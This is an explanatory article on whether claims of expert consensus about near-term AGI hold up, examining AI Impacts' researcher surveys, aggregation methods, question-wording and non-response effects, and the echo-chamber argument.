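# Do AI experts agree that AGI is near, or does the agreement come from an echo chamber?

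## What does it mean to say that experts agree AGI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build one. People in and around these companies regularly predict when AGI will arrive, and the date is often only a few years away. Some writers take this as a sign that experts now broadly expect AGI soon. Others answer that the agreement exists only among people who read and talk to one another, and that the wider field is divided or expects AGI much later.

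The dispute is partly about what researchers, forecasters and company staff believe, and how they came to believe it. But much of it arises because "AGI", "near", "expert" and "agree" each have more than one meaning. Two people can therefore describe the same set of opinions in opposite ways, even if both report the numbers correctly.

### What the dates refer to

The everyday definition of AGI leaves open whether the system must be able to control a robot body, whether it must cost less than a person, and whether it counts if it can do every separate task but can't be given a whole job.

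The best-known surveys of researchers use narrower terms than AGI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its milestones include high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could take over every occupation completely. In the 2023 round, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. A writer can quote either year as the date when "researchers expect AGI".

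A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AGI will arrive, usually the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving. "Near-term" AGI means AGI within about ten years of when the prediction is made.

Group timelines are nearly always medians, which don't show how closely the members agree. Suppose nine researchers in 2026 predict that AGI will arrive in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2036, 2040, 2045, 2071, 2080 and 2100. The median is the middle answer, 2040, but only two of the other answers are within five years of it. A third of the group expects AGI by 2030, and another third expects it after 2070. Nine researchers who all answered between 2038 and 2042 could have the same median, even though they agree far more closely.

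Each timeline is also only a midpoint, the year by which one person thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive. A researcher who answers 2040 may well see a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2032, and could truthfully tell one journalist that AGI is probably more than a decade away and another that it might be six years away.

### Three claims that go by the name of consensus

Someone who says that experts agree AGI is near could mean any of the following:

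1. Most experts expect AGI soon (the majority claim).
2. Most of the people closest to the work expect AGI soon (the insider claim).
3. Most experts agree that nobody can rule out AGI soon (the possibility claim).

The nine invented researchers show that some of these claims can be true of a group while others are false. Only four of the nine have timelines of 2036 or earlier, so the majority claim is false. If those four are the ones who work at AI companies, the insider claim is true. The possibility claim is probably true as well, since even a person with a timeline of 2080 may grant a 5% chance of AGI by 2036. It is much the weakest of the claims, and nobody can test it without a specific probability, because hardly anybody puts the chance at exactly zero. It may still be enough for some purposes, since people insure their houses against risks far smaller than 5%.

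Problems arise when writers use evidence for one claim to support a different one, such as when they report what the heads of AI companies expect and conclude that "experts" expect it.

AGI forecasting has no recognised qualification, and at least four groups of people have some claim to be called experts. Published AI researchers know how the systems work, and a survey of everyone who publishes at the main venues does not select people for their views on AGI. But most of these researchers study particular methods, and designing algorithms is a different skill from predicting when a technology will arrive. Company staff see new systems before the public does, but people who think AGI is close have a strong reason to join a company that is building it. Those who think the whole approach is mistaken have a reason to work elsewhere. Company staff also have a financial stake in the outcome.

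Another group is trained forecasters, especially the "superforecasters", who have an unusually accurate record on earlier forecasting questions. Most of those questions were about the near future, and most superforecasters know less about AI than the researchers do. The last group is scenario writers, who produce detailed accounts or quantitative models of how AGI might come about. They have probably spent more hours on the exact question than anyone, but few people would spend months on it unless they already thought AGI might be near. This is a general problem in looking for better-informed opinion, since groups that have thought harder about AGI include more people who took up the subject because they expected it.

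### The view that agreement is emerging

Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, gave the supposed agreement its best-known name, the "San Francisco Consensus". He has forecast dates for three different things, only one of which is AGI. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reports that he explained the consensus in April 2025 and that, at Harvard that December, he said AI that can learn from itself was four years away. Music Business Worldwide's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* reports that he expects AGI in three to five years and superintelligence, which he defines as computers smarter than all humans put together, in about six years.

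Schmidt states the idea most fully in *The San Francisco Consensus*. He grants that AI experts disagree publicly about the danger of extinction, about regulation, and about whether companies should release their models openly. But he thinks most of the people leading AI development agree that making models larger will keep bringing rapid progress, that the AI revolution will come sooner than people had expected, and that it will bring enormous benefits. He adds that many AI experts now expect superintelligence within two to five years. This is the insider claim, though "many" could mean a majority or a sizeable minority.

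Schmidt has explained the name in two different ways. Music Business Worldwide reports that he chose it because "everyone who believes this is in San Francisco". In a podcast conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, he says he chose it because everyone in San Francisco believes it, then adds "everyone I know, anyway". The first explanation means that nobody outside the city holds the view, and the second that everyone inside it does. Together they describe a local opinion, and by adding "everyone I know" Schmidt concedes that his evidence comes from his own acquaintances.

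Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes a more guarded case in *The Case for AGI by 2030*. He observes that "more and more people" say AGI might arrive before 2030, and points to the growing confidence of chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. He thinks there is a surprisingly good argument for AGI by 2030, but not that it is guaranteed. This is close to the possibility claim, and because Todd relies on arguments about the technology as well as on other people's beliefs, it could hold even if most experts disagree.

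### Bouchard's argument

Yarrow Bouchard has made the opposite charge on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has come to worry a great deal about AI. Bouchard once helped run a university group in the movement. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (Yarrow, 2025), which she posted under her first name alone on 6 April 2025, lists reasons for doubt. Most concern the technology, but one is that the people who keep up the talk of near-term AGI seemed to her an insular subculture, whose members quote ever smaller numbers to each other and reinforce each other's ideas. In the autumn she followed it with *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) and then, on 28 October, with a post that presented the survey results and warned readers about the guesses they were used to hearing.

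Taken together, the posts contain an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Many people who believe in near-term AGI rest that belief largely on other people's guesses.
2. The guesses that reach them are a biased sample. People repeat a shockingly early date more readily than a date in the next century, because it is more interesting, and they hear mostly from their own social circle.
3. Broader samples of AI researchers and superforecasters give much later dates, and about three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will lead to AGI.
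4. Nobody has offered a good principled reason for trusting the early guesses over the later ones.
5. So anyone who relies on expert opinion should expect AGI a good deal later than their circle does.

Bouchard thinks all AGI forecasts are guesswork, and she does not claim that the majority of experts are right. She argues that if people do trust such guesses, they should not trust only the ones they happen to have encountered.

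The sampling premise doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith or change their mind. If a reader hears only from the five researchers with the earliest dates in the invented group of nine, the median date she hears is 2030, ten years earlier than the median for the whole group. Whether this has happened with AGI is an empirical question. The premise is plausible but not obvious, because startling scepticism also gets repeated.

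The premise about broader samples depends on which experts one counts and when they spoke. The researcher survey that Bouchard relies on dates from October 2023, and the superforecaster surveys from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, as she acknowledges. The three-quarters figure is also weaker support than it looks, because it concerns whether scaling will produce AGI, not when AGI will arrive. A researcher can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within ten years. Someone who gives scaling a 15% chance of producing AGI also counts as a doubter but still accepts the possibility claim.

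The most contestable step is the claim that there is no principled reason to prefer the early guesses. Defenders of short timelines think there are several. They say that company staff have seen more of what is coming, that scenario authors have at least worked through the steps, and that the researchers' answers about tasks and occupations, 69 years apart, suggest many of them gave the question little thought. A sceptic can reply to each of these, for example that staff have incentives and that a worked-out scenario can still be wrong. But the defenders' reasons are of the kind Bouchard says are missing, and someone who finds them good enough can accept the rest of the argument and keep a short timeline.

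Even if every premise holds, the argument removes only one reason to believe that AGI is near, namely the number of people saying so. It does not make near-term AGI improbable. The insider claim is only about what insiders believe, so disagreement among outsiders does not refute it.

### Bubble or echo chamber

Bouchard uses "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" almost interchangeably, as most people do. In *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles* (*Episteme*, 2020), the philosopher Nguyen argued that these are different conditions and that confusing them leads people to look for the wrong evidence and try the wrong cure.

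An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, and it can form by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics. They are all intelligent and reliable, but he would hear everything about new developments in opera and miss that his country was sliding into fascism.

Bubbles also make people overconfident, because agreement feels like confirmation. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads many copies of the same newspaper and grows surer of the headline with each one. The problem is less obvious when nobody is copying. Suppose a man who believes in the Paleo diet chooses advisers he trusts because they believe in it too. They may all have reached that opinion independently, but his way of choosing them guaranteed that they would agree, so their agreement should count for much less than if he had chosen them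 on some other basis. A company that hires people who are excited about building AGI, and then finds that its staff expect AGI, is in a similar position.

Nguyen accepts that some borrowed opinions have value. Most scientists who accept that the climate is changing rely on climate specialists rather than analysing the data themselves, but their agreement still carries weight because they have good reasons to trust those specialists. An AI researcher who takes her timeline from a colleague with a strong forecasting record may also have good reasons for her trust.

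An echo chamber is a group whose members trust each other far more than they trust non-members, even though they may hear outside views perfectly well. Members give each other unusually high credit and treat outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest. To belong, a person must accept certain core beliefs, including the ones that justify this distrust. Nguyen adds that every plausible real case he has come across also has some way of turning disagreement into support. For example, a leader tells the group in advance that outsiders will deny its doctrine. When they do, the prediction has come true, and the leader gains credit. He believes he has seen echo chambers form around diets, exercise programmes and particular academic sub-disciplines, as well as in politics.

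Bubbles and echo chambers need different tests. To look for a bubble, one could ask people who expect AGI by 2030 what the typical published researcher said in the large surveys. If they guess much too early, and move their own dates later when they see the real figure, they were in a bubble. If they already know the figure, they were not, at least on this point. They could still be in an echo chamber, and Nguyen criticises several studies of political media for missing this distinction. Those studies found that partisans see plenty of news from the other side and concluded that echo chambers do not exist, but the data counted only against bubbles. Pollock restates Nguyen's point in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, noting that an echo chamber can contain dissent.

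Evidence of an echo chamber would have to show whom people trust and why. A researcher could give two groups of believers the same argument against short timelines, attributed to a respected insider for one group and to a known critic for the other, and see whether the second group rates it much lower. Another test is whether believers say "he hasn't used the latest models" even of critics who use them every day. Distrust alone is weak evidence, because everyone has to decide whom to believe about subjects they cannot check, and some outsiders deserve to be ignored. Nguyen looks for distrust of people because they are outsiders, whatever their record. Sceptics could equally show this distrust if they have learned to treat every early date for AGI from a company employee as an attempt to raise money.

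Bouchard makes both accusations. She describes a bubble when she says that people hear a skewed set of guesses, and something closer to an echo chamber when she says that the community is closed to criticism and intolerant of disagreement. Her remedy, showing her readers the survey numbers, addresses only the bubble. On Nguyen's account, readers who have learned to distrust the people behind those numbers would be unmoved, or would become more certain of what they already believed.

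## When do AI researchers expect AGI when a broad sample is asked?

Published researchers are the easiest experts to sample fairly, because conference proceedings and journals list their names. AI Impacts has contacted people on such lists for four rounds of its ESPAI survey, and their replies provide most of the evidence about when the wider field expects AGI. Other teams have run smaller surveys with different questions, which are useful mainly for checking the ESPAI results.

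### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts defines HLMI and FAOL for its respondents before asking for forecasts. It tells respondents to ignore anything in which simply being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would choose to use them for it. For HLMI, it also tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption. In its *FAQ* on methods, the group describes the survey rounds as very similar, apart from a few extra questions and a move from two publication venues to six in 2023.

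AI Impacts combined the answers of the 352 researchers who replied in 2016 into an aggregate forecast, which gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 and of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2136. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, reports that the median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance of arriving within 50 years and a 90% chance within 200. Yet 65% of respondents thought AI had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first.

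Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers separately in 2019. The researchers' aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same year AI Impacts had found.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 738 respondents again gave 2060 for HLMI. Their date for FAOL was 2164, 28 years later than the 2016 group's.

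The forecasts then changed a lot in just over a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the forecasts of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. They also thought several narrower achievements were at least 50% likely by 2028, including an AI system building a payment-processing website from scratch and one creating a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work.

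The most recent answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, with a notice titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. Both dates moved earlier again. AI Impacts had sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

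According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Having too few company researchers would probably make the aggregate date too late, while having too many optimists would make it too early.

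The table's figures for 2024 come from Portfolio, and those for the earlier rounds from *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
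| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

### How AI Impacts turns the answers into a date

AI Impacts asks each person who gets the HLMI question for three estimates rather than a single date for AGI. Half estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person's answers give three points on a graph of probability against years.

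The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers. Suppose a respondent gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and a candidate curve has the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ at the same three years. The analysts pick the curve that makes this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

Once everyone has a curve, the analysts take each calendar year in turn and average the probabilities that all the curves give for it. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that HLMI will exist by year t, the aggregate for n people is:

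F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. In 2023, AI Impacts applied this method to 1,714 responses about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and got 2047.

2047 is the year by which the researchers' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%. The 2026 review calls it a "median estimate", but it is not the middle of the individual answers, as 2040 was for the nine invented researchers. Three people who each give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 produce the same headline date as three who give it 95%, 50% and 5%, because both groups average 50%.

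Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. He found that the fitted curves can misrepresent individual answers. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, and the analysts' method sometimes matches two of them and mostly ignores the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. However, when Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through all three points, the aggregate hardly changed.

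The averaging has a larger effect. When asked about HLMI within ten years, the median respondent in 2023 gave 10%, but the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave high probabilities. For distant years, averaging lowers the forecast instead. By 2500 most of the fitted curves for full automation of labour are near 100%, but enough of them stay low that the averaged FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski used the median probability for each year instead, which gives a less spread-out forecast, but he has very little confidence that this method is better and says he chose it for convenience. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL are about the same under either method, so they depend less on the choice of method than the 20% and 80% dates do.

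### How far apart the researchers are

Earlier graphs of the ESPAI results had a narrow band around the average curve, marked as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows the uncertainty in the average, which is small because the survey had thousands of respondents. A casual reader could easily think that 95% of researchers fall inside it. Adamczewski found that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

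He therefore shows the middle half of respondents, leaving out the quarter with the lowest probabilities and the quarter with the highest. He also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two ways of asking about the same thing. On his pooled curve, the median respondent gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of the researchers thought automation by then had less than a 1% chance and another quarter thought it more likely than not. For 2103, it runs from 25% to 100%.

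The pooled date of 2073 combines the results of two questions that got very different answers, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. He pools them because people choose one when there are two results, and they seem to choose the earlier. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the dates. That is a tiny sample, but six of the seven gave only the earlier HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date.

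Pooling also exaggerates the disagreement, as Adamczewski acknowledges, because some of the spread comes from people having answered different questions. He also reports the raw answers to a single wording, which avoid this problem. The table below covers the half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. About 15% of people gave the 15th-percentile answer or a lower one, and about 15% gave the 85th-percentile answer or a higher one.

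| Asked in October 2023 for the chance of | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The researchers disagree about when HLMI will arrive, even though they all read the same definition of it and were asked about the same year. Some gave a 4% chance of HLMI by 2043, while others gave 75%.

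The ten-year rows directly test the claims about near-term AGI. The majority claim fails for this sample, since the median respondent gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2033. That result supports the possibility claim, because it means at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more. The question about occupations gives the possibility claim little support, since at least half of the respondents answered 0%. Some of them may have meant "too small to bother with", but even so, whether researchers think AGI soon is a real possibility depends on which version of AGI they have in mind.

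The table also shows that about 15% of respondents gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. In the other half of the sample, where people named years, about 15% put the 50% date at 2030 or earlier. Near-term AGI was therefore a minority opinion among published researchers in 2023. Even so, a writer could have found hundreds of well-qualified researchers with short timelines to quote, and at least as many who dismissed the idea.

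Respondents nearly form two camps on full automation of labour. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities they gave for it happening by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so few answers were close to the average. He found that answers about HLMI were spread more evenly.

### A survey about method

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scholarly societies, reported a survey with 475 respondents. Most of them (76%) thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Bouchard's three-quarters figure comes from this survey.

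The question was about a method, not a date, so some of the 76% may still expect AGI soon, and some of the other 24% may think that scaling will work but take 40 years.

Most of the AAAI respondents disagree with one reason people give for short timelines, that scaling will be enough to reach AGI. Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus includes the belief that making models larger will keep bringing rapid progress. The respondents could accept that and still think progress will stop short of AGI. The result is some of the best evidence that the wider field doubts the usual route to near-term AGI, but it doesn't show when the field expects AGI to arrive.

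The survey is also evidence about the approaches of its time, and its respondents had seen none of the systems that companies released in 2026. Only a repeat of the survey could settle whether they would regard those systems as scaled-up versions of the approaches they were judging or as something new. If they saw them as scaled-up versions, some might answer differently now, but even a great success in 2026 by systems they considered new wouldn't show that they had been wrong.

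### A small poll from October 2026

The online publication Cybernews has much more recent answers, though from far fewer people. It questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, gives the main results on AGI:

- 22.3% think AGI exists already.
- 24.3% expect it within two years.
- 19.4% expect it in three to five years.
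- 3.9% think nobody can ever build it.

The first three groups include 68 of the 103 people, so the median answer would be three to five years even if everyone else gave a later date. Most researchers therefore seem to expect AGI in the near term. Less than two years earlier, the ESPAI respondents had given 2042.

The two results are much less comparable than they look, mainly because the definitions differ. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. A system can meet that description even if it fails at many jobs, and however much it costs to run. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A researcher could say without contradiction that AGI exists now and that HLMI is 20 years away.

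Some respondents also seem to have interpreted the definitions loosely. Cybernews asked separately about superintelligence, which it described as a system considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech reports that 5.9% think such a system already exists.

Cybernews also could not have drawn its 103 participants at random, because no complete list of eligible people exists. Playtech describes the participants as people who had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning, including preprints, which are papers that have not yet been through peer review. That is a far looser requirement than a paper at one of six leading venues. If the sample had been drawn at random from all AI researchers, the 22.3% who say AGI exists could represent about 14% to 30% of the field. That margin is wide but tolerable, and the share who expect AGI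 within five years would still be a majority. But the margin doesn't account for any difference between those who took part and everyone else who qualifies.

The poll's timing may also have made people with strong views about AI more willing than usual to respond. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French article on the poll, describes it as coming amid growing tension over AI safety, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned and spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade.

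The poll is more informative about how opinions fit together. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the respondents (54 people) think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% think current methods are enough and 26.2% think they may be. Of the 103 respondents, 68 say that AGI exists or will within five years, so at least 19 researchers must hold both views. Unless some of them think that AGI already exists and also still needs a breakthrough, those 19 expect the breakthrough within five years. The AAAI panel's 76% could also include many people who doubt current methods but have short timelines.

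The poll shows that some published researchers now think AGI, in an ordinary sense of the term, is already here, and that many others expect it soon. It can't show how common these views are in the field, and it doesn't extend the ESPAI series to 2026.

### Level, spread and direction

In every ESPAI round, the 50% date has been more than ten years away for HLMI and more than 70 years away for FAOL. These surveys suggest that the typical published researcher did not expect near-term AGI at any point up to December 2024. By autumn 2026, the latest answers were nearly two years old.

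The HLMI date has never moved later between rounds. Portfolio reports that it was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time passing, and the other 19 are a change of opinion. Almost all of that change came after the summer of 2022. The date had stayed the same for the six years before that, and Zhang and colleagues had independently found nearly the same date.

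The shift toward earlier dates has also slowed. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 and 2024 rounds each came fourteen months after the previous one. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier over the first interval and five years earlier over the second. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, then 18. Two intervals are too few to reliably project either date forward to 2026.

AI Impacts expanded its sample from two venues to six in 2023, which could account for part of the large jump. This change can't easily account for the further move in 2024, when the team again contacted authors from six venues. But AI Impacts didn't follow a fixed group of respondents over time. For the 2024 round it invited people who had published in 2023, and many researchers have entered the field since 2016. Some of the shift may therefore come from newcomers who had short timelines from the start, rather than from researchers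 changing their minds.

All these shifts are small compared with the differences between respondents. Among those who named years for HLMI in 2023, the date they gave a 50% chance was seven years away at the 15th percentile and 50 years away at the 85th, a gap of 43 years. The aggregate date had moved by 13 years since the previous round. An aggregate can move that far while researchers remain as divided as before, so earlier dates alone don't show that they are coming to agree.

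The averages also don't show why opinion moved. Researchers may have drawn their own conclusions from the new systems, or they may have adjusted towards earlier dates they heard from the people around them, and the averages would look the same in either case.

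## How much do the answers depend on the question and on who replies?

The researchers who answered ESPAI in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that can do every task (HLMI) and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation (FAOL). AI Impacts randomly chose who got which question, so the 69-year gap almost certainly comes from the questions rather than from differences between the people who answered them. Most of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to never replied, which may also have distorted both dates.

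### Tasks and occupations

An occupation seems to be either one large task or a bundle of smaller ones. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems to follow that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. HLMI should then never arrive before FAOL, and for any year t:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The researchers answered the opposite way. The median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her colleagues call the gap surprising in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and say they do not know what causes it. The predicted dates were more than 60 years apart in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 56 years apart in 2024.

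Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who expect a war or a collapse might give FAOL a later date. This can't explain much of the gap. Suppose one person held both median views, a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 undisturbed years and a 2% chance of FAOL within 20 years, with or without disruption. If disruption were the whole explanation, she would have to put the chance of 20 undisturbed years at no more than 2/30, or about 7%, and few people can be that pessimistic.

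The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asks when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asks respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In 2023, the most common answers were computer and mathematical work (91) and the sciences (77). People who got the HLMI question had no such hard case in mind. If this explains the gap, the later FAOL date might be the more considered one, or the examples might simply have led people to give a later one.

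Respondents may also have interpreted the wording differently. From testing the questions, Grace and her colleagues suspect that some people picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have estimated when employers would replace their staff, although AI Impacts tells them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Even the 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's definition rules out.

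The two dates come from different random subsets of respondents, with 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, so the gap between them does not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. Some readers conclude that the respondents had not thought the matter through, which has some support, since only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. But if respondents understood "occupation" to include physical work or adoption, they may have had coherent views about two different events.

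A better test would put both questions to the same researchers, point out that one seems to imply the other, and see which date they change. Until somebody does that, the gap is good evidence that many researchers have no date in mind that would stay the same if the question were reworded, but poor evidence that they are worse judges than people with short timelines. To show that, a critic would need to reword the question for company staff or scenario writers and find that their answers don't change.

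### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the timing questions also affects the answers. AI Impacts uses a "fixed-years" version, in which respondents give probabilities for set years, and a "fixed-probabilities" version, in which they give years for set probabilities. A researcher with a settled opinion should give answers that fit the same probability curve in both versions.

In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, around 2040. The fixed-years group put it 34 years away, around 2057. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts had again assigned people at random. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in its earlier surveys. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight to get the well-known date of 2047.

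One plausible explanation is that people choose answers that seem cautious. Someone with no clear view who is asked for a probability ten years from now may write 5% or 10% because a small number seems safe. If she is asked instead for the year when the chance reaches 50%, 15 or 20 years from now may seem a reasonable guess. She may not have held either view before she opened the survey.

The 17-year gap between the versions is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. A team that had used one version in 2022 and the other in 2023 could have reported a large change of opinion when there was none, or missed a real one.

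Wording can matter far more when the probabilities are small. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a study of extinction risk led by Ezra Karger. When it asked people for a percentage, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When it first showed people examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the chance as "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

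Grace doubts that this undermines ordinary survey answers. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. She also points out that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to give a whole percentage, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Her reply is fair for answers in the middle of the range, but the possibility claim, that nobody can rule out AGI soon, often relies on small percentages that a different format might shrink. A survey that asked about AGI within ten years in both formats would show whether it does.

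### What non-response can do to an average

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from six publication venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The addresses worked for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of those people (15%) responded.

Non-response bias depends partly on how many people reply and partly on how different they are from everyone else. Let r be the share who reply, and let d be the average answer of those who reply minus the average that the others would have given. The survey's average is then too high by:

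(1 − r) × d

In the 2023 survey, respondents gave an average probability of 18.3% to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within ten years, but 85% of those invited did not reply. If the people who did not reply would have averaged 8%, the average for everyone invited would have been about 9.5%, roughly half the published figure. If they would also have averaged 18.3%, the low response rate did not change the average.

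Raising the response rate from 4% to 15% only reduces the multiplier in the formula from 0.96 to 0.85, so the response rate alone is a poor guide to a survey's accuracy. A survey can be accurate with few replies if people ignore it for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as a full inbox, but even many replies can give a badly wrong result if people who dislike the survey's premise don't answer.

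AI Impacts therefore tries to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they take part. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, so that people with no special interest in AGI would have a reason to answer. It had tested the payment on two small groups, and the group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate. It also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

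To see whether this had worked, the team looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Several groups had been less willing than average to take part:

- Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person on the list.
- Women were 66% as likely.
- People whose work had at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely.

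These differences distort the dates only if the groups have different timelines. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If they made up 40% of the list but only about 34% of the respondents, because fewer replied, the survey's average date would be about eight months too late. That is far smaller than the effects of wording. Citation counts and years in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts.

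This check can't tell us whether the researchers who replied hold different views from those who didn't, because public profiles don't show what people think about AGI. Two researchers of the same age, in the same country and with the same number of citations, may have HLMI forecasts that are 50 years apart, and only one of them may care enough to answer.

Grace and her colleagues add that only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so few can have been enthusiasts or campaigners. But in one comparison in the paper, 1,113 respondents had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, against 621 who had given it little or very little. Nobody knows how much thought the 85% who didn't reply had given it, so these numbers can't show whether interested people were over-represented.

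### Objections to the survey, and Grace's defence

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects complaints from researchers invited to take the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from a perspective preoccupied with human extinction, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would eventually be built. The article also reports that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, the movement whose forum hosted Bouchard's posts.

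Dietterich clearly refused to take the survey because of his opinions. If people who doubt that HLMI will ever exist tend to refuse, the survey misses some of the latest dates, and its aggregate forecast is too early.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that there can't have been many such refusals among people who saw the questions. Only about 15% of those who looked at the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. In the worst case, the 15 out of every 100 who left would all have given HLMI no chance within 20 years. The median of the whole 100 would then be the answer at about the 41st percentile of the 85 who replied, instead of the 50th. It would be somewhat below the reported 30%, but the general result would stand.

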